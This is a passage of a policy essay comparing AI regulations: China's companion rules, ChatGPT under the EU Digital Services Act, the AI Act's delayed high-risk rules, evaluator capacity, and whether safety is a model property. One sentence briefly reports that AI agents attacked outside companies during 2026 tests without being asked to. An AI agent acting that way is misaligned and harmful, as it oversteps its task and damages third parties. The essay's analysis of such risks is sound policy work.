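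Voluntary protections can also disappear when a company is sold. The chatbot company Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features before it went bankrupt. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warns that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

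### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require more assessment than California's. They cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must submit a safety assessment to its provincial internet regulator before launch. It must submit another when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

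The assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. It must also describe how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme situations, protects children and elderly people, and handles complaints. Officials review the reports on paper every year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before they list it.

Much of this is evidence about users, and the user thresholds are easy to apply. But the listed contents don't include a comparison with people who don't use the service, so a provider could report long sessions without finding out whether those sessions make people lonelier. The fines are also small for a large company, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and up to twice that when a violation harms someone's life or health, although officials can also order the service to stop.

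The rules exclude work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools that don't provide continuing emotional interaction. A general-purpose assistant could arguably be covered or excluded. Many people use the same assistant for work and to confide in, and the four-week trial that examined loneliness and dependence used ordinary ChatGPT. The rules are less than five months old, too new to have much of an enforcement record.

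### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. The designation brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

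The DSA uses "systemic risk" more broadly than the AI Act does. Its categories include harm to elections, public health, children and mental wellbeing, and a risk can come from the service's design or how it works. Under the DSA, OpenAI therefore couldn't leave out emotional dependence by arguing that older models cause it too, though the EU's Code of Practice for frontier models permits that argument.

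It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. Someone who asks it to search for today's election news is using the search engine, but a conversation about a divorce may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, so it may also distinguish between ChatGPT's functions.

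The duties begin in January 2027, and OpenAI's first assessment under them is still to come. Research on other companies suggests what the data rules could make possible. For example, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using its access as an approved researcher to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. This is a systemic-impact evaluation whose question Google can't choose.

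The DSA also has a voluntary code on disinformation, with 43 commitments, yearly audits for the largest services that sign, and "structural indicators" to help measure its effects. But Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, reports that in February 2025 the Commission and national regulators still had to urge signatories to implement those indicators, and any signatory may withdraw.

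### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems come closest to a duty to examine AI where people use it. They apply to particular uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A company that sells a system for ranking job applicants must test it and manage its risks. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights.

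None of these rules apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

The delay weakens the Code drafters' argument that other parts of the AI Act were better suited to address discrimination. The most relevant of those parts will now apply sixteen months later than planned.

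The same amendment addressed one gap with a ban. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Legislators didn't need a new evaluation duty for this because they had already decided that such output is unacceptable.

### Harms that fall between the laws

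The table compares frontier AI law with the chatbot, platform and high-risk rules. "If systemic" means a developer must analyse the harm further only if the harm meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

| Harm | Frontier AI law | Other laws | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a general-purpose assistant | EU: if systemic. US: no duty | California and China cover companion services. The DSA may cover ChatGPT's chat function from January 2027 | Assistants outside those definitions |
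| Bad medical advice from a chatbot | EU: reports of deaths and serious harm. US: no duty | The DSA covers health risks from ChatGPT's search. Rules for AI in medical devices start in August 2028 | What users decide after an ordinary chat |
| Bias in hiring or lending | EU: if systemic. US: no duty | EU high-risk rules from December 2027 | Small biases that add up across companies using the same model |
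| Political manipulation | EU: compulsory assessment. US: no duty | The DSA covers risks to elections | Effects on voters outside the EU, or through smaller services |
| Fewer junior jobs | EU: if systemic. US: no duty | No duty to measure total employment | Almost all of it |
| Growing sameness of writing and ideas | EU: if systemic. US: no duty | The DSA covers media pluralism | Effects on schools and science |

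Most of the gaps have one of two causes. Some harms come from general-purpose products that don't meet the legal definition of a companion, a search engine or a high-risk system. Others come from many companies using AI at once, and no single company has to examine the combined effect. A wider definition could fix the first problem but not the second. For example, it wouldn't help an economist work out why graduates can't find jobs.

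### Would wider duties weaken tests for catastrophes?

Even if the gaps are real, closing them through frontier AI law could do harm. Few people can test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and the same people may have to write any new reports on bias or dependence. Regulators also have limited time. If wider duties caused a developer to miss a dangerous capability, the result could be worse than the harms those duties were meant to reveal.

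Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators and six weeks before a release, or 120 person-weeks. Its tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control take 100 person-weeks. An automated test for bias in rating job applications takes another 5, which fits easily. A trial of emotional dependence takes 40 more, for a total of 145. The developer must then hire more people, delay the release or cut 25 person-weeks of work, some of which could come from the tests for catastrophic risks.

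The trial causes a problem only because the same staff must finish it before release. It wouldn't if university psychologists ran it after release with public money. A law could therefore avoid most of the conflict by requiring, before release, only those tests of effects on people and rights that take little staff time, and by assigning the longer studies to others.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the Code applies to 15 companies, the most its chairs expected, the unit has about three people for each. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the Office might do little with fifteen studies of teenagers' wellbeing. With its present staff, it seems at least as likely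 to enforce the new duties poorly as to neglect the old ones.

The AI Office has also hired outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Four lots cover the Code's compulsory risks, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech. The tender set aside €5.6 million for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and about €1.2 million for sociotechnical risks. The sociotechnical money could have paid for more research on weapons, but it was 13% of the total, and officials could see and limit that trade-off in advance.

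Under the Code, developers can set discrimination aside as a non-systemic risk. But the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice gives all five lots similar tasks, including workshops to model each risk, so the AI Office should get its own analysis of harms that a developer has decided not to examine.

**Evaluators.** The contracts give mixed evidence on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, will lead the lot on weapons and do red teaming for the lot on manipulation, so some of its specialists may have to divide their time. At least part of the sociotechnical work went to a consultancy, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The consultancy's staff probably would not otherwise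 have tested whether models can help with pathogens.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. This problem could get worse if every new duty meant another contract with the same few developers. Public funding for some of the work would give evaluators another source of income.

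Developers can rush safety testing even when the law doesn't give them wider duties. The eight states' lawsuits allege that OpenAI accelerated its safety testing at a time when US law didn't require it to study users. The courts haven't ruled on this, but commercial pressure could plausibly lead developers to rush tests whatever the law covers. A minimum testing period would address that pressure directly.

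No one appears to have directly measured whether broad duties have made any developer's catastrophic-risk tests worse. The argument that they do is a good reason to separate the work and fund it properly, but a weak reason to leave the other harms unstudied.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Another argument for keeping these duties out of frontier AI law is that model developers are the wrong people to carry them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two ways of assessing safety. Engineers traditionally judge a self-driving car "downstream", on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. Frontier AI developers usually work "upstream", testing a model for dangerous behaviour without a specific use in mind.

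The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think upstream work can achieve only a limited amount. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email may say only that a project is due and the recipient should open a document, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the website, and the model that wrote the email is given no information about it, so a developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails.

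Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of harmful websites, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming but change its purpose. Since testers will always find that someone can misuse a model, they should try to discover what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside testers to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model may have to admit that it can't prevent the attack.

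The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows an exception for output that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it makes sense to study models to understand harm from bad medical advice. In the Oxford medical trial, the models identified conditions well when tested alone, but people using them did not, which suggests the essay could have taken its argument further.

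Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others in the product or its setting, so the choice has to be made case by case. Recent AI agents strengthen this reply. A model that writes one email lacks the context to detect the attack, but an agent that chooses the victim, builds the website and steals the password has nearly all of it. In 2026, agents attacked outside companies during tests, though nobody had asked them to harm those companies. Better isolation might have stopped them, but the models' behavior was also part of the problem.

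*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restates the case for working downstream. Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report behind California's SB 53. The three now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat aligning models as one defence among many. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They are also starting a research organisation that will test agents on long, open-ended tasks and measure particular benefits and harms of AI. Their position therefore supports more research at every layer and offers little support for having developers test models while nobody studies the results.

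People downstream often can't do this work alone. Misra and Mitra (2024) argue in *Navigating AI Safety* that power is unevenly divided between the companies that build AI and those that use it, leaving users with little influence over the technology. Suppose a school buys a homework helper. Its teachers can notice that pupils have started copying wrong answers without knowing that the developer replaced the underlying model last week, that the developer's own tests had found the same fault, or that forty other schools have complained. If the law made the school responsible for assessing the product, it would also have to make the developer share that information.

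### Three legal arrangements

Suppose a developer gives its general-purpose assistant a memory that lasts for years. The assistant gets better at helping people with long projects, but some teenagers become dependent on it, and political campaigns find that it can wear down a voter's objections over many conversations. Legislators could deal with these harms in at least three ways.

**One broad statute** would make a single regulator responsible for all of these effects. The developer would file one assessment, and the regulator could notice when the same feature was causing two problems. The law would also cover products that are neither companions nor search engines. But the regulator would need psychologists and economists as well as security experts, and the law would face the objection that a developer can't predict every use. The AI Act is the nearest existing example, since it covers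 frontier models, high-risk systems and banned practices. Its history shows that duties in the same law may not fit together. The Code let developers treat discrimination as someone else's responsibility, and legislators then postponed the rules for the companies that were supposed to deal with it.

**Separate laws with shared data** would assign each harm to a specialist regulator. The developer would tell the frontier AI regulator about the new memory feature and its test results. That regulator would pass the relevant results to the chatbot regulator, which could order a study of teenagers. If the study showed that the assistant became more persuasive after months of use, the chatbot regulator would send that finding to the frontier AI regulator for its assessment of manipulation. Schools and other deployers would receive notice of the change and any known faults.

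This arrangement uses expertise well, but it depends on officials sharing what they have, including commercially sensitive results. It also leaves a harm uncovered if no regulator is responsible for it, as with junior hiring. The EU could try it most easily, because the Commission enforces both the AI Act's frontier rules and the DSA's rules for very large services. The DSA also gives researchers access to data, which could help with harms that no regulator is looking for.

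**A narrow statute with public research** would keep the developer's legal duties focused on catastrophes, while a public body studied dependence, employment and education. This option would protect evaluators' time before release and probably be the easiest of the three to pass. But the researchers could find that the memory feature harmed teenagers and have no way to make the developer change it. They might not even reach that finding if the developer refused to say which users had the feature. Research funding can replace a duty to conduct studies, but the law would still have to provide access to data and the power to act on the results.

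Where separate laws already exist, keeping them and sharing data seems the best of the three options. Elsewhere, a narrow statute with public research is a reasonable start if the statute also requires companies to supply data. In California, companies will report chatbot referrals to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while SB 53's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. As a small first step, legislators could require the two offices to share relevant reports and require companies to include their number of users in the chatbot report, so that officials could at least calculate a referral rate.
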